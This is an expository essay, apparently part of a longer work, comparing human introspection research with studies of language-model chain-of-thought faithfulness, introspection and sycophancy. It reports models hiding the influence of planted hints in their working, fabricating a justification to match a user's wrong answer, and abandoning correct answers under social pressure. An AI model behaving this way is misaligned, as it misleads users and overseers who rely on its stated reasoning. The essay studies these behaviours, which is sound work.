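In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that such experiments ask people about things they never attended to. On their theory, we can reliably report what we are attending to while we attend to it. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 aloud says "340" and "68" because those numbers are in her short-term memory. If an experimenter later asks about something she never noticed, she has nothing to remember and has to infer an answer. The shoppers had no reason to think about where the stockings lay, which explains their mistake. But this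 also limits what thinking aloud can reveal, because people won't mention an influence they don't notice.

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013), an interviewer helped people recall a choice by asking what they had seen and felt as they made it, before revealing the switched photograph. The participants then detected 80 per cent of the switches. This shows that people can remember a choice much better than the original experiment suggested. It is weaker evidence that they know what caused the choice, because describing the chosen face at length would make the wrong one easier to spot, whether or not the description included the real reasons.

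Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, provide stronger evidence that people often do know how they made a choice. In five studies of 1,144 people in total, each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films. The options differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the participants' choices. On average, a person's reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without such people.

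People estimated how much weight they had given each factor in their choices more accurately than observers who saw all of those choices and could earn money for accuracy. So the choosers were probably not just inferring the weights from their own behaviour. They were less accurate about their method of choosing, such as whether they had used a shortcut, than about the weights.

These results are compatible with the stocking experiment, because the participants had to look at the attributes to make their choices. A person's explanation is therefore fallible evidence of how they reached a conclusion, and it is better evidence of what they considered than of what influenced them without their noticing.

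### Planting a hint

A chain of thought is the nearest thing a language model has to thinking aloud, since the model writes it before the answer. Researchers test its faithfulness by planting an influence, much as Nisbett and Wilson did:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say C.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that an expert favours B.
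3. If the answer changes to B, check whether the working mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which the working acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the working acknowledges it in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25 per cent. The other 60 answers don't count, because they show no sign that the hint influenced them.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. In one version, which resembles the stockings experiment, they showed models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards that position, but they gave other grounds in their written reasoning. That year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead altered the written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. They found that how much the answer depended on this reasoning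 varied greatly from task to task.

By 2025 developers were training models to reason at length, and Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two such models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the relevant cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful written reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

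Young applied the method to 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Low faithfulness was common among these models but not inevitable, with rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, the rate of acknowledgement in the working was 53.9 per cent for an expert's opinion and 35.5 per cent for a hint to stay consistent with an earlier answer. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

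The figures depend on who or what decides whether a hint has been acknowledged. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about an expert's opinion, agreement between methods was sometimes hardly better than chance.

A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared the working with the answer shown to the user. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, words related to the hint appeared in both texts 32.4 per cent of the time, in the working alone 55.4 per cent, and in neither 11.8 per cent. Someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the references to hints. But the study searched for key words, which for some hints included ordinary ones such as "pattern" and "evaluation". Working that included "the professor prefers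 B, but I should check" would count as acknowledging the hint even if the model went on to give a different reason for its answer. The study shows where models mention hints, but not that they know a hint decided the answer and conceal it.

### Whether leaving out the hint makes the working false

A model's working can leave out a hint without saying anything false. Suppose a friend had told the colleague at the clinic over lunch that reminders never work, and she had then gone back to the records and found the new counting rule herself. If she cited the rule and didn't mention the lunch, her explanation would be incomplete, but the rule would still be what changed her mind. Similarly, a model may look harder at option B because an expert favours it, and then find a good argument for B.

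The hint method may also exaggerate the problem by using hints that are too easy to follow. A model can pick the option an expert recommends without any working, so the working it writes need not reflect how it chose. Scott Emmons and colleagues found that working tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Bowen Baker and colleagues argue that even unfaithful working can help people monitor models for dangerous behaviour, as long as it usually contains signs of that behaviour.

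This defence is sound, but how much it excuses depends on what we want explained. Leaving the hint out of the working may not matter if we ask which steps led the model to B. But if we ask why the model chose B instead of C, the hint is at least part of the answer, because the model chose C without it. A reader who sees only an argument for B will wrongly expect the model to choose B whether or not an expert has recommended it.

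The defence also requires that the argument for B helped lead the model to that answer. The model had the same question and the same knowledge the first time, and it chose C. The hint may have led it to a new consideration, or it may have chosen B first and then written an argument to fit. The written working could be identical in both cases, so reading it more carefully won't always show which happened.

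### Working that does no work

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answers depend on its written steps. They took correct multi-step solutions from a model, replaced one step with a false one, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, the false step hadn't determined it. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a fairly small model from Google.

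| Task | Usual accuracy | Ignored the false step | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The division between ignoring and correcting depends heavily on the instructions given to the language model that sorted the results, but the last column does not. Errors spread much more often on tasks the model found hard. Jia and Mu checked that the difference wasn't due to planting different kinds of error in different tasks. False statements in words led to wrong answers in only 6.5 per cent of cases in school mathematics, while false numbers did so in 64.5 per cent of cases in harder arithmetic. A model trained specifically for reasoning followed false steps less often.

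The experiment shows that a chain of thought can contain a statement that the model silently disregards. It doesn't show that the original working on easy problems played no part in reaching the answer, because the model could still see the question and the steps before the false one, and could use them to work out the answer again. Someone who finds a wrong number in her notes may also rework the answer, although she needed notes the first time. On hard problems, the working matters more to the answer, but Jia and Mu point out that this doesn't make it an accurate description of the computation inside the network.

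Readers may also misjudge which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by having a model finish the same problem many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*),

where V(*s*) is the probability of reaching the model's original answer from the text so far, *s*, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the probability once step *a* has been added. In one geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made an error. The first time, this made no difference to the probability. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the probability rose from about 0.52 to 0.94, an advantage of 0.42.

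Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps by reading the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the data allowed. Special training helped a lot when the answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. People might do better or worse than these models.

The measure can also miss steps that matter. If a model multiplying 17 by 24 would always begin by writing that 17 times 20 is 340, adding that step doesn't change the probability of its answer, even if the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues also found that when a small model was allowed to think at length, the share of its responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24 to 61 per cent. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began. But the probability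 at the start includes the benefit of all the working still to come, so it can be high even when the model hasn't yet solved the problem.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should look for reasoning mainly in a model's internal states and treat written working as a partial view of them. Some experiments support this. On certain tasks, models keep much of the benefit of writing out their working even when meaningless filler replaces it, presumably because the extra words give the network more computation. Other researchers have found that a model's internal activity can indicate whether its answer will be correct before the written working does. Wang accepts that reasoning can take place in the written working when a system makes the answer depend on it. If a model translates a problem into a short computer program and another system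 runs it, anyone can see how the program produced the answer, but not why the model wrote that program.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compared a model's explanation of an answer with the process that produced the answer. Researchers traced the internal activity that contributed to the answer when Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, added 36 and 59. They found two main parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two paths led to 95.

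When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the tracing found no such procedure. The model had learned to explain sums from people's written explanations and to do them because that improved its predictions, and nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method.

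People also explain a skill by the rule they learned at school. An English speaker who says "an hour" and "a house" without thinking may, if asked why, recite a rule about vowel sounds, though she may have heard the rule only after she could already speak correctly. By contrast, someone who works out 36 + 59 by adding 36 and 60 and then subtracting 1 will usually describe those steps if asked, because she paid attention to them. The model's explanation is more like the grammar rule than the account of the sum.

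The model answered without writing out any working. If a user asks it to write "6 plus 9 is 15, carry the 1" before answering, those words may affect the result. The model may still add 6 and 9 in some unfamiliar way, but the larger steps would be written out, and researchers could alter them as Jia and Mu did.

In another example from the same work, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model had no calculator, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. The tracing showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get the 0.8 it needed. The model took its premise from the hint, so the hint did more than draw attention to a good argument. Jia and Mu note that such tracing takes a lot of work and has covered only individual examples, so we can't tell from it how common this is.

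### Asking a model about its internal states

A model that misdescribes its arithmetic may still be able to report some of its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by inserting a known concept into a model's activity and asking whether the model detected an injected thought. For example, he subtracted a model's activity on ordinary text from its activity on text in capital letters, then added the difference to its activity in an unrelated conversation. In a successful run, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, it detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never claimed to detect one when there was none.

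The model sometimes reported that something was unusual before it had written anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred the anomaly from its own words. Observers could have matched the shoppers' explanations just by thinking about stockings, but nobody could have guessed the concept Lindsey injected by reading the conversation.

Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply, such as "bread" in response to a sentence about a crooked painting, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for bread into its earlier activity, it more often said it had meant the word and gave a reason. Its judgement of what it had intended therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. The reason was still a confabulation, like those people gave Johansson and colleagues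 for choosing a face they had rejected.

Lindsey claims that current models have a limited ability to notice and report their own states, but that this ability is unreliable and depends on context. Ely Hahami and colleagues found it to be fragile in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025). Under Lindsey's procedure, a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also named the injected concept 20 per cent of the time, but it did far worse when they changed the wording or gave it a choice of concepts. It was better at judging the injection's strength, with up to 70 per cent accuracy when guessing would have given 25 per cent.

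Noticing a planted concept also falls short of knowing why one reached a conclusion. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to testing that knowledge in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), using a method much like the one Morris and colleagues used on people. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose one home, loan or holiday over another according to randomly generated weights, which the training examples never stated. When asked, the models reported those weights fairly accurately, and further training in reporting made them more accurate. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have got them from general knowledge of what people want in a home. They may have inferred the weights by considering how they would choose in various cases, rather than having direct access to them, but the reports would still be informative.

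### Finding what a model is disposed to say

Researchers can also try to read a model's states without relying on its reports. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues published work on verbalizable representations, internal states that a model is disposed to put into words. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, explain and apply their method, the Jacobian lens. For each layer *ℓ* of a network, the lens is a matrix:

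J(*ℓ*) = average over *t* of Σ ∂h(*L*, *t*′) / ∂h(*ℓ*, *t*), summed over *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Here h(*ℓ*, *t*) is the list of numbers representing the network's state at layer *ℓ* when it processes the word at position *t*, and *L* is the last layer. The matrix records how much a small change in that state typically changes the last layer's states at the same position and later ones. Researchers estimate the matrix from a large sample of ordinary text. They can then multiply a state by it and convert the result into word probabilities, just as the model does with its last layer. The most probable words are those the state makes the model more likely to say, even if it never says them.

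If the lens showed "professor" throughout written reasoning that discussed only biology, we would have reason to suspect that the professor's opinion had influenced the answer, though we would have to alter the model's state to find out. The lens only lists words, so it falls well short of Chalmers's thought log. It could also miss an influence that never makes the model more likely to say any particular word, just as the shoppers' commentary would have missed the effect of the stockings' position.

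To detect unfaithful working, Wang and colleagues used the lens to find which words distinguished the internal states behind faithful and unfaithful workings for the same questions. They then trained a simple classifier on how these words emerged as the working progressed. Words related to the problem, and later to checking, marked faithful working, while words related to explaining and reporting marked unfaithful working. Averaged over five sets of problems, the classifier's balanced accuracy was about 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Language models that judged the text alone averaged about 0.58 with one of the two models tested. The internal states thus contain information about faithfulness that these judges didn't detect in the text. But the classifier learned from workings already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, so it can't be more trustworthy than those labels.

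### What a good explanation shows

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 was wrong about what the model had done, but it gives a good reason to believe that the answer is 95. A good explanation shows that an answer can be justified and that the speaker can justify it, which takes some ability if the problem is new and nobody has supplied the reasons. If the colleague at the clinic started from a hunch, she was still reasoning when she found figures to support it, though they weren't what first convinced her.

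Checking the justification will expose some unfaithful explanations without looking inside the system. The cosine of 23,423 is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees, so a calculator is enough to show that the model's figure of 0.8 was wrong. But checking could not show that the model's account of the addition was unfaithful, because every step in it is correct.

This makes no difference to someone who only needs the sum, but it matters to a doctor who wants to know what a model will recommend for her next patient. Suppose the model advises against a drug and cites the patient's kidney results, and the referral letter also mentioned a specialist who dislikes the drug. The kidney results may be an excellent reason to avoid it. If they were also the model's reason, its advice should change when she enters normal results and leaves the letter unchanged. If the model was following the specialist's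 opinion, it will probably give the same advice and cite another reason.

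## Whether changing one's mind shows sensitivity to reasons

The doctor learns what the model's advice depends on by changing the kidney results and asking again. People run a rougher version of this experiment whenever they argue, by offering someone a new consideration and seeing whether she changes her mind. The colleague at the clinic, who gave way to one objection but not the other, showed what philosophers call reasons-responsiveness, which means changing one's view when given good reasons and keeping it otherwise.

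Changing one's mind doesn't by itself show sensitivity to reasons. People also give way because the other person is charming or angry, or keeps repeating the same point. Language models readily give way too, and researchers use the term "sycophancy" for their tendency to agree with the user regardless of the merits. Before judging a person or a model, we need to know how much a given challenge should change their view.

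### How far a challenge ought to move someone

Bayes' rule gives the usual answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

This is the same calculation we used to measure the force of the mimicry objection, except that the evidence is now a challenge to a claim. The prior and posterior odds are someone's odds on the claim before and after the challenge. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the challenge if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

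Suppose the colleague is 0.7 confident that the reminders work, so her odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Someone asks, "Are you sure?" If people ask this about true claims as often as about false ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay near 0.7. Then someone raises an objection that is 20 times likelier to come up if the reminders don't work. The likelihood ratio is now 1/20, so her odds should fall to about 0.117 and her confidence to 0.117/1.117, or about 0.10.

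Being asked "Are you sure?" can be evidence against a claim. Suppose someone's confidence in a claim is 0.7, and her manager asks this question twice as often about false claims as about true ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and her confidence should drop to 0.54. Asking again adds no evidence unless the manager has learned something in between. If she treated five repetitions as independent evidence, her confidence would wrongly fall to 0.07.

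The rule leaves the likelihoods to the person applying it. Someone who took every frown as near-proof of a mistake could follow it perfectly and still be very bad at telling good objections from bad ones. To test whether a person or system responds to reasons, we therefore have to compare how it responds to sound challenges with how it responds to empty ones. How often it changes its mind overall won't tell us. Suppose two systems each face 50 sound challenges and 50 empty ones. The first gives way to 40 of the sound ones and 5 of the empty ones, and the second gives way to 22 and 23. Both change their answers 45 per cent of the time, but only the first is responding to reasons, because it gives way far more often when the challenge is sound.

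### How well people do

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, proposed that reasoning evolved for argument, to help people find reasons that will convince others and judge the reasons others offer. They therefore expect people to be biased and undemanding when defending their own views, since they can improve on a weak reason once somebody objects. They expect people to be more exacting about others' reasons, because accepting bad ones can harm them. Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil in which 9 per cent of students solved the Wason card task alone, but 75 per cent of groups solved it after discussion.

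In *The selective laziness of reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested the same idea with a trick like the switched photographs. Participants solved logic problems and gave their reasons, then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among participants who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer. People can therefore detect a bad argument that they were willing to give themselves, if they think it is someone else's.

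Critics doubt the evolutionary account. The psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that people also reason to plan and to imagine the consequences of a choice, when there is nobody to convince. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in 2019 that people who think more analytically are better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the false ones suit their politics. This is surprising if solitary reasoning mostly defends what we already believe. Trouche's result holds whichever side is right, because the dispute is about what reasoning is for.

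People also yield to empty pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers followed the group, although people judging alone almost never went wrong. Some yielding is reasonable, since agreement among several honest witnesses is usually good evidence. But some participants said afterwards that they had known the group was wrong and had gone along anyway.

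The best evidence that argument can change beliefs people care about comes from conversations with a machine. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it by answering that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The conversations did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, so participants weren't simply agreeing with whatever the machine argued.

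Follow-up experiments tested whether the facts were what changed people's minds. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the model's instructions and found that the conversations stayed effective under most of them, but not when the model had to persuade without facts and evidence. In another follow-up, it made little difference whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. These results count against explaining the effect by the model's charm or by participants' awe of the technology.

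In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. It raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. When they told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. So the participants were responding to evidence, or to what they took for evidence, and they couldn't check most of it during a short conversation. Similarly, a juror who convicts because of a forged letter is responding to a reason, even though the reason is false.

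### How much a user's opinion is worth

Sycophancy has a known source in training. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that human raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views, so training on their preferences rewards agreement. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it flattered people. But a model that shifts towards a user's opinion isn't always being sycophantic, because the opinion may be evidence.

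Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate sycophancy from treating an opinion as evidence. They asked models how probable an outcome was, such as a negotiation ending in agreement. They asked again after adding that a named person believed it would happen, and a third time after replacing that person with "I". They counted any extra weight a model gave the user's belief over the named person's as sycophancy. All six untreated models they compared showed some. The extra weight would raise a probability of 0.5 to only 0.52 for GPT-4o mini, but to 0.76 for a very small Llama model. However, that Llama model had given the named person's belief no weight.

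The control is a good idea, but it may be slightly unfair to the models. A user who describes a negotiation may know more about it than a stranger with a common first name, and a sensible listener would take that into account.

Atwell and colleagues also calculated what each model's probability should have been by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own estimates of the prior and the likelihoods. Models that had reacted too little to the evidence often came closer to the correct figure when the user stated an opinion, because the opinion pushed them in the direction that the evidence should have. So even when a model reaches exactly the right degree of confidence, this is weak evidence that it responds to reasons, unless we know what changed its confidence.

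### Assertion against argument

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, came close to measuring the contrast directly. They asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, then challenged each answer with a different answer from another model. If the first answer was wrong, the challenger's was right. They varied how they presented the challenge, and also had each model compare the two arguments side by side with no user involved. The table shows how often the models ended up with the challenger's answer.

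| Form of the challenge | Overall | When the first answer was wrong | When it was right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C" | 84.5% | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 53.8% | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22 |
| Formal, with full reasoning | 56.1% | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21 |
| Formal, with half the reasoning cut | 43.3% | 51.9% | 34.3% | 18 |
| Formal, with the answer alone | 24.1% | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15 |
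| Both arguments side by side | 43.6% | 55.7% | 31.1% | 25 |

The casual assertion contained no argument, but it swayed the models most, making them abandon three out of four correct answers. The quality of an argument also mattered. A separate model scored both sides' reasoning in 319 of the cases with full reasoning. The challenger's reasoning tended to score slightly higher than the other side's when the challenge had succeeded, and clearly lower when it had failed.

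The last column shows how well the models discriminated, and it varies much less than the others. The gap of 17 points after a bare assertion can't come from the quality of the argument, because there was none, so it must reflect something the models already had, such as a shakier grasp of the questions they had got wrong. Adding full reasoning to a formal challenge made the models switch to the right answer 35 points more often and to the wrong one 29 points more often, which raised the gap from 15 points to 21. The models were sensitive to being given reasons, but only slightly to whether the reasons were good. They discriminated best when nobody was arguing with them, which suggests that they could weigh the arguments better than they did in conversation. Kim and Khashabi also noticed that the models seldom apologised when they gave way. Instead, the models altered or discarded their earlier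 reasoning to fit the new answer, much as people confabulate reasons for a choice they never made.

Two later studies each isolate one side of the contrast. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to arguments without pressure. The researchers had each of seven models write arguments for wrong answers, then showed these to a model that had just answered the question correctly. They introduced each argument neutrally, as reasoning that supported another choice. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, abandoned its correct answer 97.3 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 17.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B, the steadiest model.

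Giving way to a well-made argument for a false conclusion can be reasonable. Someone who half remembers a rule of law may be right to defer to ten coherent sentences about it. The differences between subjects fit this. Models changed 80.8 per cent of their answers about moral disputes but only 20.9 per cent in elementary mathematics, where they could check the argument themselves. The argument's length hardly mattered on average, though two of the smaller models gave way about 10 percentage points more often to ten sentences than to one.

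People and models are both less critical of reasoning they think is their own, which is harder to defend because authorship doesn't make an argument any better. When Nikeghbal and colleagues told each model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session, every model gave way more often, by 7 points on average and by nearly 19 in one case. Trouche's participants were stricter with their own arguments when they took them for someone else's.

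The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. They also didn't test whether a good argument would correct a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have got a perfect score.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) also applied pressure without arguments, in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*. They took questions that nine reasoning models had answered correctly and followed each with eight messages in random order. One message called the answer stupid, one claimed that most people disagreed, one claimed expertise, and two named a wrong answer. On a measure that penalises early lapses most, eight of the nine models held their answers more consistently than GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning. The reasoning models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wavered at least once on 30 of the 621 questions it had got right, and Claude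 4.5 on 347 of 664, although Claude had the best score before the pressure began.

By the Bayesian standard, none of these messages should have moved a confident model far, and an expert's disagreement should have moved it more than a stranger's guess. But Li and colleagues found that claiming expertise was the least effective message for most models, while a user's tentative suggestion of a particular wrong answer was the most or second most effective for all of them. They suggest that claiming expertise may arouse suspicion. It may also be easier for a model to adopt a supplied answer than to find a new one.

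Some benchmarks now try to measure both justified and unjustified changes of mind. *Certainty robustness* (2026), for example, scores the two separately, and distinguishes flatly contradicting a model from expressing doubt about its answer.

### The same change for different reasons

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) describes two models that changed their answers under the same pressure but were doing quite different things. The study covers about 760,000 exchanges with eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each exchange, a model gave an answer, a user added one line, and the model answered again. In a matched exchange, the researchers removed the user's line and asked again, so they could subtract the changes that would have happened without it.

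On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident contrary opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge that stated no opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 13 and 22 points. So when a challenge gives no reasons, how readily a model seems to give way depends on the kind of challenge the examiner uses.

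Contrary opinions also moved the models much more on questions where they were undecided. Huang and Zhang had put each moral question to each model 21 times beforehand, and the effect of a contrary opinion was about 40 points larger where the answers were split than where all 21 agreed. We should expect some of this from Bayes' rule. Someone who is 0.52 confident changes her answer after a slight nudge, while someone who is 0.7 confident can lose more confidence and still give the same answer. But Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 points more often even where its 21 answers had been unanimous, which a slight nudge doesn't explain.

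The most informative results come from problems with a right answer. Six models had to follow two numbers through many rounds of a simple program and say whether one of the numbers ended above a threshold. When the researchers simply asked again, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out numerical work in 15 per cent of its replies. After most of the civil challenges, it did so in at least 70 per cent, and between 85 and 94 per cent of those replies reached the correct answer. When presented with a contrary opinion, it changed wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points.

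Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answers even more readily, but rarely because it had worked anything out. When it was given a contrary opinion and wrote no working, it switched 98 per cent of the time, and it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In one exchange it wrote that it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new value that was also wrong.

Neither model had received a reason to change its answer, but a challenge can prompt a search for reasons even when it gives none. If someone asks the colleague "Are you sure?", she may go back to her spreadsheet and find that she has added a column twice. She would then be right to change her mind, because the spreadsheet gave her evidence even though the question didn't. So a change of mind isn't unjustified merely because the challenge contained no reason. We have to check whether anything relevant came between the challenge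 and the new answer, as it did with Sonnet and usually didn't with Haiku.

Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's earlier answer to 21 problems with a complete derivation, then kept the challenge the same and varied only whether the derivation was correct or contained a planted error. Under two challenges that gave no reasons, Sonnet corrected the faulty derivation in 57 and 38 per cent of cases and abandoned the correct one in 6 and 4 per cent. We would hope to see this contrast in a reasoner, but it comes from one model on a small set of problems. When the researchers tried new problems, they couldn't confirm that a correct derivation protected the answer from being abandoned.

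The working a model writes out may not be what produced its answer, and the study does not show what happened inside the models. But Sonnet's improvement doesn't depend on how its working reads. A system that merely went along with the user, with or without arithmetic to justify giving in, would not end on the correct side nine times out of ten.

### Whether the same arguments move people and models

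A model could respond to reasons and still weigh them differently from people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with people using ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that has changed it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't, and had eight models play the poster and judge each reply.

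Agreement was slight. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.08 and 0.18, with GPT-5.5 the highest. People and models both found longer replies and replies with links more persuasive. But when a reply brought in material that the original post hadn't mentioned, people were more likely to change their minds and the models were less likely to. Replies that relied on emotion alone, which made up only about 1 per cent of the total, persuaded 42 per cent of people and 24 per cent of the models.

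The study did not include a second group of people for comparison. Each poster had a history and a temperament that the models had no information about, and a human stranger playing the same part might not have done much better. The study does show that the models had something in common, since they agreed with one another much more than with the posters.

All eight models became harder to convince when Chen and colleagues had them predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer rather than play the poster. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted an unsuccessful reply in 37.6 per cent of its judgements as the poster, but in only 8.6 per cent as an observer. The arguments were the same, so the models must have been responding partly to being the one addressed. Kim and Khashabi's models were also more critical as judges than as parties to the argument.

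### Whether a changed answer is a changed belief

So far we have counted changed answers. That isn't enough, because some of Asch's participants changed their answers without changing their minds. Atwell and colleagues avoid this problem by using "belief" only for the probabilities a model states, and make no claim about its internal states. That is reasonable for measuring sycophancy, but a model's stated probability could change for the same reason those participants' answers did.

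*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes cases that look very like this. A model often argues for one conclusion in its working, then gives the opposite answer, the one the user favours, in the final line. The paper therefore treats sycophancy as changing the model's answer but not its view. This may be right, but the model could also have settled on its answer without relying on the working, in which case the working may not show its view.

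We can learn more by asking for the same judgement in different words. Someone who has come to think an action acceptable will say no when asked whether it was wrong and yes when asked whether it was acceptable. Huang and Zhang asked their models both questions after challenging them. In 37 of 90 combinations of model and challenge, pressure made the models more inclined to say no to both, and in only 9 did it make them more inclined to say yes to both. Part of the change they measured was therefore a drift towards one answer regardless of the question, not a new opinion about the action. If a belief has changed, the change should persist when the question is reworded and show up in whatever else depends on the belief. Taking responsibility for withdrawing a claim also partly requires this.

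The remaining difficulty is that a model's change of mind usually ends with the conversation, whereas Costello's participants still doubted their conspiracy theories two months later. If a belief is a lasting disposition of the model, then a user's arguments usually don't change what the model believes.

A model that corrects itself in one conversation and repeats the mistake in the next may still have responded to a reason. Consider a man with severe amnesia who follows a proof, sees that he was mistaken and says so. He will make the same mistake tomorrow, but that doesn't show that he wasn't reasoning today. Philosophers such as L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman distinguish belief from acceptance, which is taking something as a premise for a particular purpose. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. What a model does within a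 conversation often looks more like acceptance than belief, but acceptance can be responsive to reasons too. The lawyer should change her line of defence when a witness refutes it, and we can judge how well she does so without knowing what she believes.

### When the machine does the persuading

Models are now better than most people at changing people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

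To persuade a stranger, a system needs some usable model of what persuades people. It has to find considerations that matter to the stranger, answer objections it hasn't seen in that form before, and choose what to say next based on what the stranger has just said. A fixed script can't do much of this. When the system persuades by argument, it also has to keep track of which claims support which conclusions, which is a substantial part of reasoning.

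People can be persuaded by things other than argument. Someone may give to charity because the person asking was warm or persistent. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that models persuaded best by packing their messages with information, but that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A system could learn that people are swayed by a large number of factual claims without being any good at telling which claims are true. To find out whether listeners are responding to the reasons, researchers have to take the reasons away, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand did.

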